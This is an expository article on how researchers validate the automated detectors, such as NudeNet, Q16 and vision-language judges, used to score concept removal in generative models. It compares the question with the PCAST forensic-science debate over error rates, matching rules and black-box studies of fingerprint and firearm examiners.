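# Validating the automated classifiers that judge whether a concept was removed from a model

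## How removal is tested and which detectors do the scoring

Concept removal means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a given kind of content, such as nudity, a living painter's style, a celebrity's face or instructions for making a pathogen. Researchers mostly call it erasure in image generators and unlearning in language models. To test whether it worked, they generate outputs from the model before the change (the original model) and after it (the altered model), then use a detector to count how many contain the concept. A detector is any automated classifier that labels whether forbidden content is present, including a suitably prompted language or vision-language model. Published claims that a concept is gone usually depend on this count, and therefore on the detector.

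### Concept removal in images and in text

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Most removal research uses Stable Diffusion, an open model trained on a vast collection of captioned web images that included pornography and the work of living painters, so it learned to imitate both. Filtering its output is a weak remedy because anyone can download the weights and turn the filter off. Retraining on cleaned data takes a lot of computing time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) cite 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and they still got explicit images from that model. Removal methods edit the existing weights instead. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set two goals for the edited model.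 Its images should no longer overlap with the original model's when a prompt calls for the target, and should stay the same for all other prompts. If the target is Van Gogh's style, a prompt for a Van Gogh picture of a man in a wheat field should produce roughly the same result as that prompt without his name. Nobody can compare all possible images, so Liu and colleagues accept detector accuracy as a workable substitute.

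In a language model, the target of removal is something the model can say. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask that the altered model give low probability to a set of target answers and their rephrasings, while its behavior elsewhere stays close to the original's. Rephrasings are hard to score. One of their test questions asks in which language a certain author writes her books. After a standard unlearning method was applied, the answer's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The low score suggested that the removal had worked, but the model still gave the correct answer, "She mainly writes in English".

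### The scoring pipeline

Papers test removal in much the same way. The researchers choose a set of prompts, generate outputs from the original and the altered model, and run a detector on both sets of outputs. A decision rule (a threshold, a list of labels that count as the concept, sometimes a prompt) turns the detector's raw score into "present" or "absent". The researchers then report the share of outputs marked "present", or how far that share fell after the model was altered.

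Gandikota and colleagues (2023), for example, tested nudity removal with the 4,703 prompts in I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a public collection of prompts that tend to produce objectionable images, often without asking for them. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists the I2P prompt "assassin striking its victim by bouguereau" for its own nudity test. The prompt doesn't mention nudity, but Bouguereau painted many nudes.

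The 2023 team generated 4,703 images from each model and ran them through NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. NudeNet flagged 796 images (17%) from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the original model, and 134 (3%) from the altered one. The published chart instead shows the percentage change from the original model, which works out to a fall of 83% for the altered model and 48% for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had 417 flagged images. A footnote says that NudeNet has a higher false positive rate for male genitalia and that the researchers checked this label by hand.

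Every step of the test can change the final score. Kim and colleagues retested the 2023 method, ESD, and found nudity in 8% of its outputs on I2P prompts but in 67% on Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts built to bring back the erased concept. Two 2026 papers also use different decision rules, with NudeNet thresholds of 0.7 and 0.45 and different label lists.

Object removal is tested with the same pipeline but a different detector. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten everyday classes one at a time, generated 500 images of each, and counted how often an image classifier's top prediction was the class in the prompt. For the removed class, that share fell on average from 78.2% to 12.6%. For cassette players, however, it was only 15.6% even with the original model. Stable Diffusion may draw cassette players badly, or the classifier may fail to recognize the ones it draws, and the score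 doesn't show which.

### What the detectors are

Praneeth Bedapudi released NudeNet, a small open-source network, in 2019. It detects body parts in an image and gives each a label, such as "exposed buttocks", and a confidence score. According to Liu and colleagues, it was trained on a custom collection of images. NudeNet does not assess context, so a verdict of "nudity" means only that a body-part label scored above the threshold.

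Q16 detects a wider range of content, including violence as well as sexual material. It is built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs to place images and matching text close together in a shared numerical space. Q16's developers tuned it on photographs that people had rated for their moral content. Because it flags images only as "inappropriate", it cannot by itself show that a particular concept has been removed.

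The object classifier in the 2023 test was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 assigns every picture to one of those categories, none of which is Van Gogh or Pikachu. Some papers instead use YOLO, a family of object detectors.

Artistic style needs its own classifier, most commonly a vision transformer (a standard type of image network) fine-tuned on WikiArt, an online collection of paintings labeled by artist. The UnlearnCanvas benchmark provides another, a larger vision transformer trained on the benchmark's own stylized pictures, which cover 60 styles and 20 object categories. For faces, researchers use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source network trained to recognize a fixed list of famous people, so it can't identify anyone else.

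For text, the simplest detector is string matching, which searches the output for a name, a key phrase or a stock refusal and counts the hits. It needs no training, and its errors are easy to foresee. A search for "English" would have caught the leaked answer about the author's books, but it would also have flagged a reply that she never writes in English. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned on prompts and replies that annotators had labeled safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. It suits tests for harmful replies but is of little use for testing whether a model still knows a harmless private fact, because a reply that leaks the fact is not unsafe.

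The last kind of detector is a general-purpose language or vision-language model prompted with a question, such as whether an image contains Pikachu. It was trained on very large, mixed collections of text and images, not for any particular removal test, and the wording of the prompt determines most of the decision rule. This makes it far more flexible than a fixed classifier, but two teams that use the same model with different prompts are effectively using different detectors.

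### What papers use in 2026

All of these are still in use, but NudeNet is no longer the only detector used for nudity. Kim and colleagues use it as a secondary measure. Their primary measure is ImageGuard, a vision-language model specialized in unsafe images, arguing that older detectors often misclassify synthetic pictures. For styles and objects, they still use a style classifier and ResNet-50. They report both nudity scores side by side, which shows how much the results depend on the detector. The table shows the share of outputs flagged on I2P prompts for the original model and for three removal methods: ESD, a later method called RECE, and their own method, PAIR.

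| Model | Flagged by ImageGuard | Flagged by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion v1.4) | 51.00% | 29.67% |
| ESD | 8.00% | 3.00% |
| RECE | 6.33% | 4.67% |
| PAIR | 2.67% | 1.33% |

In the first row, the two detectors must disagree on at least 21% of images. One of them is wrong on each of those images unless they are counting different things, which they probably are to some extent, since the NudeNet rule here counts only four body-part labels. The middle rows matter more for choosing a method, because RECE does better than ESD by ImageGuard's count but worse by NudeNet's. Both gaps are under two percentage points, so they could be due to chance, but papers in this field do rank methods on gaps of that size.

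Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, also report NudeNet scores but distrust them because of possible bias and false positives. They add InternVL2.5-8B, an open vision-language model, which grades each image for safety from 1 to 5. The ranking again depends on the detector: RECE scores about the same as their own method on NudeNet but worse on InternVL2.5-8B. However, the two scores measure different things. The InternVL2.5-8B prompt covers gore, hate speech and illegal acts as well as nudity, so a gory image without nudity would also get a lower grade.

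*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) departs furthest from fixed classifiers. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer yes-or-no questions about roughly 10,000 images per altered model, eight for each of 20 prompts per concept. The paper gives three reasons for this choice: ImageNet classifiers have no categories for styles, characters or named people; the UnlearnCanvas classifier learned a "Van Gogh" style that doesn't look much like Van Gogh's work; and classifiers trained on natural photographs do worse on generated images. It also reports that Qwen's answers agreed much better with manual inspection.

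In *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2026), George, Murata and colleagues, largely the same team, call this kind of judging standard practice in recent studies of image unlearning. They also tried other vision-language models as judge and found that their key results changed by at most 2%. This suggests that the choice of judge matters little, but it is weaker evidence that the judges are right, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

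People and a model did not agree very closely when they judged the same images. Kim and colleagues showed 50 sets of four images, one from each of four removal methods, to 50 volunteers and to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and asked which image best removed the nudity while keeping the rest of the scene. The volunteers chose Kim and colleagues' own method 49.2% of the time, and GPT-5.2 chose it 74.0% of the time. The test gives no error rate because it compared images with each other instead of asking whether each one contained nudity. Still, doubts about NudeNet are not enough reason to trust a model that replaces it.

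### Verdict and ground truth

Measuring how often a detector is wrong requires the correct answer for each output, called the ground truth. This normally comes from people who look at the output, and they can be unsure. Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five others. Genuine works by that artist averaged only 3.85. The answer is usually clearer for nudity, but not always.

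Suppose a model produces 200 images, and careful human reviewers determine that 40 of them contain nudity. A detector then classifies the same 200 images.

| | Nudity truly present | Nudity truly absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector: "present"** | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| **Detector: "absent"** | 10 | 152 | 162 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly forbidden outputs that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 10 of 40, or 25%. Specificity is the share of truly clean outputs that it passes, 152 of 160, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share it wrongly flags, 8 of 160, or 5%. Sensitivity and the false negative rate always sum to 100%, as do specificity and the false positive rate. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table, so its denominator is 40 or 160, not the total of 200.

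The other two quantities are the base rate and the apparent rate. The base rate is the true share of outputs with the forbidden content, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The apparent rate is the share that the detector flags, here 38 of 200, or 19%. The rates nearly match because the detector's ten misses and eight false alarms almost cancel, so a reader who saw only the 19% would think the detector excellent even though it got 18 images wrong.

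The scoring pipeline produces only the right-hand column of this table (38 and 162). The 796 and 134 from 2023 are the same kind of number, as are the percentages that newer papers use to rank their methods. Filling in the other cells requires ground truth for the outputs of the models being tested, including the altered one. A removal score is only as reliable as the detector that produced it, so we also need evidence that the detector is good enough.

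## What makes a comparison method valid: the forensic debate

Courts have faced the same problem. For about a century, forensic examiners in the United States testified that a fingerprint, a bullet or a hair came from a particular person or gun, and almost nobody had measured how often such testimony was wrong. When researchers began to measure this, the resulting dispute produced an explicit standard for judging a method, and most of that standard also applies to detectors.

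### How courts came to rely on untested methods

In a feature-comparison method, an examiner compares a sample from a crime scene with one from a known source, such as a suspect's finger or gun, and decides whether the two share an origin. In *The Disregarded Necessity*, the law professor Michael Saks (2018) gives several reasons why these methods lack testing. Most of the people who invented them were not scientists, and crime laboratories had neither the skills nor the money for research. The laboratories also had little reason to want research, because judges already admitted the evidence and the public already believed it, so a study could only confirm the methods' reputation or damage it. After reading a 1999 Supreme Court ruling on expert evidence, Barry Fisher, a former director of Los Angeles County's crime laboratory, expected judges to treat his field harshly. Ten years later he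 told a conference that he was still waiting for this to happen.

DNA analysis eventually changed this. Early laboratories had no consistent rule for declaring that two DNA patterns matched, and in 1989 a New York court refused to admit a DNA match as evidence. Scientists then developed reliable procedures, which gave courts a way to check the results of older methods. By 2016, DNA testing had exonerated 342 convicted people. In roughly half of those cases, experts had either used methods that nobody had properly tested or made invalid claims about accuracy.

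In 2009 the National Research Council of the US National Academies published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review that Congress had ordered. It concluded that much forensic evidence reached trial "without any meaningful scientific validation, determination of error rates, or reliability testing". It blamed the system as a whole rather than a few bad analysts.

President Obama later asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) what else needed doing. The council responded with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), which set out criteria for validity and applied them to particular methods. Critics objected that the council had overlooked relevant studies, so it invited them to send what it had missed. Twenty-six parties replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which the council had already reviewed. In an addendum, PCAST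 (2017) did not change its conclusions on seven methods.

| Method | Verdict |
|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Established as valid |
| Fingerprints left at a scene | Established as valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Established only within a narrow range, roughly three contributors with the person of interest supplying at least 20% |
| Marks on ammunition, matched to one gun | Falls short, with one properly designed study where the standard calls for at least two |
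| Bitemarks | No studies support validity |
| Shoeprints, matched to one particular shoe | No studies support validity |
| Microscopic hair comparison | No studies support validity |

A lack of supporting studies does not prove that a method fails. For bitemarks, though, the council found positive evidence of unreliability, since examiners could not even consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

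### Microscopic hair comparison

Hair examiners look at two hairs under a microscope and judge whether they could have come from the same person. In 2016 the Justice Department called this a valid and reliable method and cited five studies of human hair. PCAST reviewed the studies and found that none supported the claim.

In the main study, from 1974, one examiner compared 861 head hairs from 100 people. In 370,230 comparisons, the examiner failed to distinguish only nine pairs, which implies a false positive rate below 1 in 40,000. But the examiner knew that every pair came from two different people, so answering "different" every time would have produced a perfect score.

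In 1990 two researchers at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's forensic laboratory ran a similar study that also included pairs of hairs from the same person. Their two examiners made no false matches either, but both correctly matched only two of the 15 same-person pairs. The method avoided false positives largely because the examiners rarely declared a match.

The FBI produced better evidence in 2002 by testing 170 hair samples from real cases with mitochondrial DNA. Examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 cases, but the DNA showed that in nine of these (11%) the hairs came from different people. The true figure could be higher, because mitochondrial DNA can rule a person out but cannot prove that a hair is theirs.

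Saks points out that the hair examiners' nine false matches make up 35% of the 26 comparisons in which DNA ruled out a shared source. The 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, which is what a juror needs to know. The 35% is closer to a false positive rate, the share of different-source pairs that examiners wrongly matched. It is only a rough estimate, because the FBI scientists did not set out to measure that rate. The Justice Department argued that the study could not provide one, since it did not report how many different-source hairs examiners had correctly excluded. PCAST accepted the point but considered the frequency of false matches in real cases far more important.

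Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison for murder after an FBI analyst testified that a hair from a stocking mask matched his. DNA testing later showed that none of the 13 hairs from the mask was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST calls a method foundationally valid if empirical studies show it to be "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate" to a degree suited to its intended use. Repeatable means the same examiner gets the same result when analyzing samples from the same sources. Reproducible means different examiners get the same result from the same samples. Accurate means examiners reach the correct answer both when two samples share a source and when they do not. None of these has to happen every time, but the studies must have measured how often each does.

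The standard has two elements. The first is a reproducible and consistent procedure for identifying the features in each sample, comparing them, and deciding whether they are similar enough to declare a match. The council calls the criterion for that decision the matching rule. The second element is a false positive rate and a sensitivity, both measured in several independent studies. These terms mean the same as they do for a detector, with "same source" in place of "present".

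Firearms examiners work without a proper matching rule. Their professional association lets an examiner declare that two marks have a common origin when they are in "sufficient agreement", meaning the examiner considers it a "practical impossibility" for another tool to have made the mark. When the council objected that this was circular, the FBI Laboratory defined practical impossibility as the certainty that comes with sufficient agreement, which is also circular.

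Consistency does not make a method valid either. Saks recalls a proficiency test in which all the examiners gave the same wrong answer. Detectors are prone to this kind of failure. NudeNet gives essentially the same score whenever it processes the same image, so it also repeats its mistakes.

Validity as applied concerns whether a valid method was used properly in a particular case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method, and must have followed it in the case. The examiner should also report the measured error rates and show that the samples in the validation studies resemble those in the case. For example, DNA analysis of a single person's sample is foundationally valid, but a laboratory can still mix up two tubes.

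The same can happen with a detector. Suppose several teams had measured NudeNet's error rates on photographs at a threshold of 0.6 and found them low. If a researcher then ran it at 0.45 on images in the style of oil paintings, those rates would not apply, and the researcher would not know how far to trust the result.

### PCAST's argument for testing

The argument starts from the premise that a verdict has value as evidence only if we know how often the method is wrong. In a 1991 case on DNA evidence, Judge John Potter observed that without a probability, jurors cannot tell whether a matching pattern is as common as a picture of someone with two eyes or "as unique as the Mona Lisa". PCAST gives the example of an expert who truthfully testifies that a stretch of a certain gene is exactly 174 nucleotides long in two samples. This match is weak evidence that the samples came from the same person,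 because the stretch is that length in more than 99.9% of people.

The next premise is that experience, training and accreditation do not show how often examiners make mistakes. Examiners rarely learn the correct answer in real cases, so they cannot count their mistakes or learn much from them. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the bureau knew of one mistake in that many identifications. That figure assumes every mistake is discovered. The FBI's later studies suggest a rate of roughly one in several hundred. Training shows only that someone has learned a method. Certificates and codes of ethics do not show that the method is valid, since a pseudoscience can have them too.

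The council concludes that only empirical testing can establish validity. For a method that depends on human judgment, this means a black-box study, in which many examiners judge samples with known answers and researchers score only their verdicts.

Both the first premise and the conclusion are open to challenge. A report on fingerprints from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) argued that an examiner may be justified in calling a match "strong evidence" without being able to say exactly how strong. This seems right, so the council's claim that an unmeasured match has "no probative value" is too strong. But people are bad at estimating that strength themselves. In one experiment, mock jurors estimated that fingerprint examiners wrongly declare a match about once in 5.5 million comparisons, a rate thousands of times too low if the FBI's studies are right.

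The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because they rule out only some substitutes for testing. Many forensic organizations told PCAST that validity could be established without testing the method itself, but according to PCAST, none of them identified another way to do it. That doesn't prove there is no other way. But an error rate is a frequency, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn it except by counting errors in cases with known answers, or by calculating it from a model checked against such cases.

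### The Justice Department's objections

The Justice Department declined to follow PCAST's recommendations. In comments dated September 20, 2016, the day the report came out, the FBI accused PCAST of inventing its own criteria and ignoring numerous published studies that seemed to meet them. When PCAST asked for those studies, the department replied in December that it had none to add.

The Department of Justice issued a longer statement after judges had begun citing the council's report when limiting testimony about firearms. The statement cites rulings from as late as November 2020, so it came too late for the addendum to answer directly, but the council's two documents already address most of its arguments.

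The department first objects that pattern comparison is not metrology, the science of measurement, so the council was wrong to impose the standards of metrology on it. The council had cited an international vocabulary of metrology in support. That vocabulary defines measurement as obtaining values for quantities and expressly excludes "nominal" properties, which have no magnitude, such as the color of a paint sample. Examiners compare patterns by eye and report their conclusions in words, such as "source identification". The department adds that the law allows experts to testify based on experience.

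The case for testing does not depend on the vocabulary, though the department may well be right about it. PCAST gives the example of a pregnancy test, which also answers in words, but which nobody would consider valid until someone had measured how often it was wrong. A detector's "present" or "absent" is the same kind of nominal verdict. PCAST left the separate question of whether evidence is admissible to judges.

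The department also argues that the council's design criteria are not all-or-nothing. There are six:

- The study uses enough examiners and representative samples.
- Nobody in contact with the examiners knows the answers.
- The researchers fix the design in advance.
- The people running the study have no stake in the result.
- Other scientists can see the data.
- Separate groups reach similar conclusions.

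The Department of Justice accepts that none of these criteria is controversial by itself, but it objects to requiring a study to meet all of them before the study counts. The recommendations in the drug-trial guidance that the council cited as an analogy are explicitly non-binding, and the international standard for testing laboratories lets each laboratory decide how to validate a method. The department prefers the approach of the AAAS report, which drew on the whole literature because studies with different weaknesses can support one another.

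This is the department's best objection. A study that meets five of the six criteria has some value, and PCAST accepts that scientists may debate the details of a design, but not whether testing is needed. However, imperfect studies reinforce one another only if their flaws bias the results in different directions. One popular design in firearms research made examiners look far more accurate than they were, and repeating it would not have corrected the error.

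Finally, the department denies that only black-box studies can establish error rates, and it doubts that the rates from these studies apply beyond their participants. An error rate depends on who took part, how hard the samples were and how the researchers scored the answers. Participants also know they are being tested, and they work without the second examiner who would check their conclusions in a real laboratory. The department writes that "Black box error rates cannot travel from place to place" and concludes that examiners who took no part in a study should not have to present its rates as their own.

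Much of this is true, and PCAST also wants studies to use samples like those in the case. But if a published rate does not apply to a laboratory, that laboratory's own rate is unknown, which is a reason to test more. Doctors report error rates for medical tests even though no rate fits every patient exactly. Saks suggests a better approach than reporting a single overall rate, which is to map how well examiners do on each type of sample so that a court can look up the type in its case. Researchers who study concept removal could use the same kind of map, since a detector may do well on photographs but badly on paintings or on the distorted figures that some altered models produce.

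### Whether a detector counts as objective

Fingerprint specialists worried that funding many black-box studies would take money away from efforts to replace human judgment with objective methods. PCAST agreed that objective methods might often be the better investment because they are usually easier to validate. A detector appears to be an objective method.

The PCAST report defines a method as objective if its steps are specified in enough quantitative detail that an automated system, or a person using little or no judgment, can carry them out. A neural classifier meets this definition because it turns an image into a score by fixed arithmetic and compares the score with a threshold.

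However, the council says the distinction matters because each step of an objective method is precisely defined, so researchers can validate the steps one at a time. With single-source DNA, they can check the laboratory work, the reading of the pattern and the matching rule separately. They have to test a subjective method as a whole, because its matching rule is hidden in the examiner's head. A neural network's matching rule is hidden as well. Anyone can download NudeNet and read its weights, but nobody can tell from them what makes a patch of pixels count as an exposed breast, or how far the patch could change before the classification changed. The classifier also still depends on human judgment, because annotators labeled the training images and researchers choose the threshold.

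A dispute over DNA software shows why automated methods still need testing. In a New York murder case, two competing programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave different results on whether the defendant's DNA was present in a sample at about 1% of the total. The judge excluded the evidence because of insufficient testing. PCAST then met the developers of both programs. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that such software needed empirical testing. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele said it did not, because his program's mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. The council was not persuaded, because even sound mathematics relies on assumptions about DNA profiles that can be wrong. An expert can examine the explicit assumptions in these programs, but a neural detector learns its assumptions from examples, so the case for testing it is stronger.

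Although a neural detector is objective in how it runs, it therefore makes sense to validate it like a subjective method, by scoring its verdicts on outputs with known answers. String matching is an exception because anyone can read the rule. A prompted vision-language model is at the other extreme because its verdict can change with the wording of the question.

Saks warns that black-box testing of examiners can never end, because people change how they work. A downloaded detector has the advantage of staying the same, so its measured error rates remain valid for as long as researchers use the same version and decision rule on the same kind of image. A model hosted by a company lacks this advantage, because the company can update it. *GEM* (2026), which presents a removal method, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether images contained characters such as Pikachu, so anyone repeating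 that test depends on Google to keep the model available and unchanged.

### NudeNet's decision rules

NudeNet is a natural test case for the first element of foundational validity, a reproducible and consistent procedure. The network itself easily meets this requirement, but each team makes up its own decision rule.

Besides the thresholds of 0.45 and 0.7 mentioned earlier, other papers from 2026 use 0.6 or 0.8. *GEM* takes 0.6 from earlier work. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 to offset NudeNet's high false positive rate at lower settings. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of images flagged, so it removes some false alarms at the risk of missing more real nudity. *GEM* uses 0.6 for scoring but 0.2 for blacking out body parts in its published pictures, so an image can appear partly censored in the paper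 and still count as safe in the results.

The lists of labels differ even more. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, count nine labels as nudity, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies, whereas Kim and colleagues count only four. *SHIFT* (2026) uses the same nine labels but counts detections instead of images, so a single image can count several times. For a broader measure of inappropriate content, it counts an image if Q16 or any of the nine labels flags it, so an image could count just because it shows bare feet.

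These choices can decide which method looks better. One paper breaks down NudeNet's detections by label for an unaltered image generator and several removal methods, using sexual prompts from I2P. For the unaltered model, feet, armpits and bellies make up 711 of the 1,042 detections, or 68%. The table shows how the totals change when these labels are excluded. UCE edits the model's weights, while SLD steers the model as it generates each image, without changing the weights.

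| Model | Detections, all nine labels | Detections without feet, armpits and bellies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1,042 | 331 |
| SLD (medium strength) | 744 | 225 |
| UCE | 646 | 358 |

With all nine labels, UCE beats SLD and cuts detections by 38%. Without feet, armpits and bellies, SLD is clearly ahead and UCE does slightly worse than no removal. The small rise in detections for UCE could be chance, but the change in ranking is too large to dismiss as chance. Both columns use the same images and detector.

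Some researchers don't accept a body-part label as sufficient evidence of nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) counts an image only if it shows recognizable explicit anatomy, which excludes male chests, underwear and heavily blurred bodies. In one adversarial test of the paper's method, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images, but none contained nudity by the stricter definition. The paper calls NudeNet's detections false positives, and some clearly are, since armor and puppets can trigger it. But NudeNet has a label for bare male chests, so when it flags one, it may be working correctly under a definition of nudity that the researchers don't share.

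The first element would not be hard to satisfy. *SHIFT* specifies the NudeNet version (3.4.2), the network file, the threshold, the labels and the unit of counting, so another laboratory could follow its rule exactly. If the whole field adopted one such rule, scores would at least be comparable.

They could still be wrong, which is why the standard also requires measured error rates. *TEA* (2026) ran two detectors on the same images from FLUX.1-dev, a newer image generator, before any concept was removed. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of them. LlavaGuard, which rates images against a list of safety categories, flagged 11.50% for sexual content or nudity. *TEA* suggests that FLUX's realistic skin may set NudeNet off, but it kept NudeNet as its main detector so that readers could compare its results with earlier papers. Similarly, judges admitted hair comparison because other judges had always admitted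 it.

The gap between 67.90% and 11.50% does not show which detector is more accurate. Finding out would require ground truth, which people can provide by labeling a modest number of images. In a test of object removal, *SHIFT* had two annotators label 120 images per concept without knowing whether the removal method was on. To meet PCAST's standard, several independent teams would have to compare a detector's results with labels like these and find similar error rates.

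## Black-box studies of forensic examiners: results and flaws

Forensic scientists have already tested human examiners on cases with known answers. Their studies produced the first measured error rates for fingerprint and firearm examination, and the disputes over those rates show how easily a test can make a method look better than it is.

### How the studies work

A black-box study, as the National Institute of Justice explains, treats an examiner's education, experience, technology and procedure as a single unit.

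The researchers make the samples themselves, so they know every answer. They might collect prints from people's fingers, or fire guns and keep the cartridge cases. They pair a questioned sample with one or more samples from a known source. Many examiners each judge many pairs and answer "identification" (same source), "elimination" (different sources) or "inconclusive". A false positive is an identification of a different-source pair, and a false negative is an elimination of a same-source pair.

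### Results for fingerprints

The FBI commissioned the best-known study after one of its examiners wrongly matched an American to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on a pool of 744 pairs of prints. Each pair had a latent print (one left by accident, often smudged or partial) and a print from a known finger. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. The researchers made the different-finger pairs difficult by searching a database of 58 million people for similar prints. Each examiner judged about 100 pairs in a fixed order and could not change earlier answers.

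The examiners wrongly identified six of 4,083 different-source pairs, or 0.1%, and wrongly eliminated 450 of 5,969 same-source pairs, or 7.5%. Both totals include inconclusive verdicts but leave out latent prints that the examiner considered too poor to support an identification. Five examiners made the six false positives, and no two made the same error. In contrast, 85% of examiners made at least one false negative.

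About seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners on some of the same pairs. The examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications and eliminations, and most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive. According to PCAST, the researchers gave four of the pairs that had produced false positives back to the examiners who had misjudged them, and none repeated the mistake.

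In a study by the Miami-Dade Police Department, examiners made 42 false positives in 995 conclusive verdicts on different-source pairs, or 4.2%. The FBI study's rate, calculated the same way, is 0.17%, about 25 times lower. The Miami-Dade pairs should have been easier, because the researchers had not searched a database for lookalikes. PCAST considered both studies properly designed, and the gap between their results shows why it asks for more than one study.

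*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), the newest large fingerprint study, tested 156 examiners on 300 pairs, using the FBI's current database, which is larger and better at finding lookalikes. False identifications made up 0.2% of responses to different-source pairs, and false eliminations made up 4.2% of responses to same-source pairs. The comparable false elimination rate from 2011 is 5.3%, not 7.5%, because the 4.2% is a share of all responses, including those where the examiner considered the latent print unusable. One participant made most of the false identifications, so the 0.2% depends heavily on who happened to take part.

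### Results for firearms

A gun leaves small marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires, and examiners compare these marks under a microscope. Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) at Ames Laboratory, a US national laboratory, tested 218 examiners on cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols (*A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*). Each examiner received 15 problems and had to decide in each whether one cartridge case came from the same gun as three others. All four came from the same gun in five of the problems, but the examiners didn't know how many did.

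On 2,178 different-source comparisons, the examiners gave 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusives and 22 false positives. Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false positives. PCAST used this study to estimate that about one in 66 of firearms examiners' conclusive verdicts on different-source pairs is a false positive, and possibly as many as one in 46.

Two large studies followed in 2023. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, usually called the FBI/Ames study, Monson, Smith and Peters (2023) had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons in total, all designed to be difficult. The false positive rate was 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, and the false negative rates were 2.87% and 1.87%. For each type of evidence, about four in five examiners made no errors. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll and colleagues (2023) tested 228 examiners,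 who were right in more than 99% of their conclusive verdicts. When inconclusive verdicts are included in the total, they correctly identified 93.4% of same-source pairs but correctly eliminated only 63.5% of different-source pairs.

Some statisticians don't trust any of these rates. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and found that nearly all shared the same flaws in design and analysis. They concluded that the error rates of firearms examiners are still unknown. One of their main objections is to how researchers count inconclusive verdicts.

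### Three ways to count an inconclusive verdict

The Ames counts give three very different error rates.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, but not as errors | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 of 2,178 | 34.8% |

The argument for the 1.0% figure, which doesn't count inconclusive verdicts as errors, is that such a verdict accuses nobody and may be the best answer when marks are faint or damaged. Ulery and colleagues use "error" only for a conclusion that contradicts the known answer. They point out that ground truth establishes whether two prints share a source, but not whether the prints contain enough information for an examiner to tell. But under this method, examiners can lower their error rate by declining to judge the hardest pairs.

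Collaborative Testing Services, a company that tests forensic examiners, counted inconclusives as errors until about 1998. The company seems to have changed this policy partly because error rates in firearms work were high, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023).

PCAST prefers the 1.5% because the evidence against a defendant normally comes from a conclusive verdict. Its example is a method that gives 990 inconclusives, ten false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Reporting a 1% error rate would be badly misleading, since every conclusion the method reached was wrong. But leaving inconclusives out lets examiners avoid difficult pairs without raising their error rate. Cuellar and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells developers of medical tests not to discard unclear results.

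They recommend the FDA's alternative of calculating each error rate twice, first treating every inconclusive as an identification and then as an elimination. For the Ames study, this gives a false positive rate between 1.0% and 34.8%. For cartridge cases in the FBI/Ames study, it gives a false positive rate between 0.92% and 51.4% and a false negative rate between 1.76% and 25.6%.

The argument for showing the upper figure is that examiners were given the wrong gun and failed to rule it out. However, the figure is a limit rather than a realistic estimate, because it assumes that examiners forced to choose would have made a false identification every time. Many firearms laboratories also forbid eliminations when two guns are of the same type, and all the Ames pistols were the same model, so "inconclusive" was the most accurate answer some participants could give under their usual rules.

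A study that publishes all its counts is useful to readers with different questions. The 1.5% rate is the most relevant of the three figures to a juror who has just heard an examiner declare a match. Someone who wants to know how often examiners can clear an innocent person's gun should care more about the 735 inconclusives than the 22 false positives.

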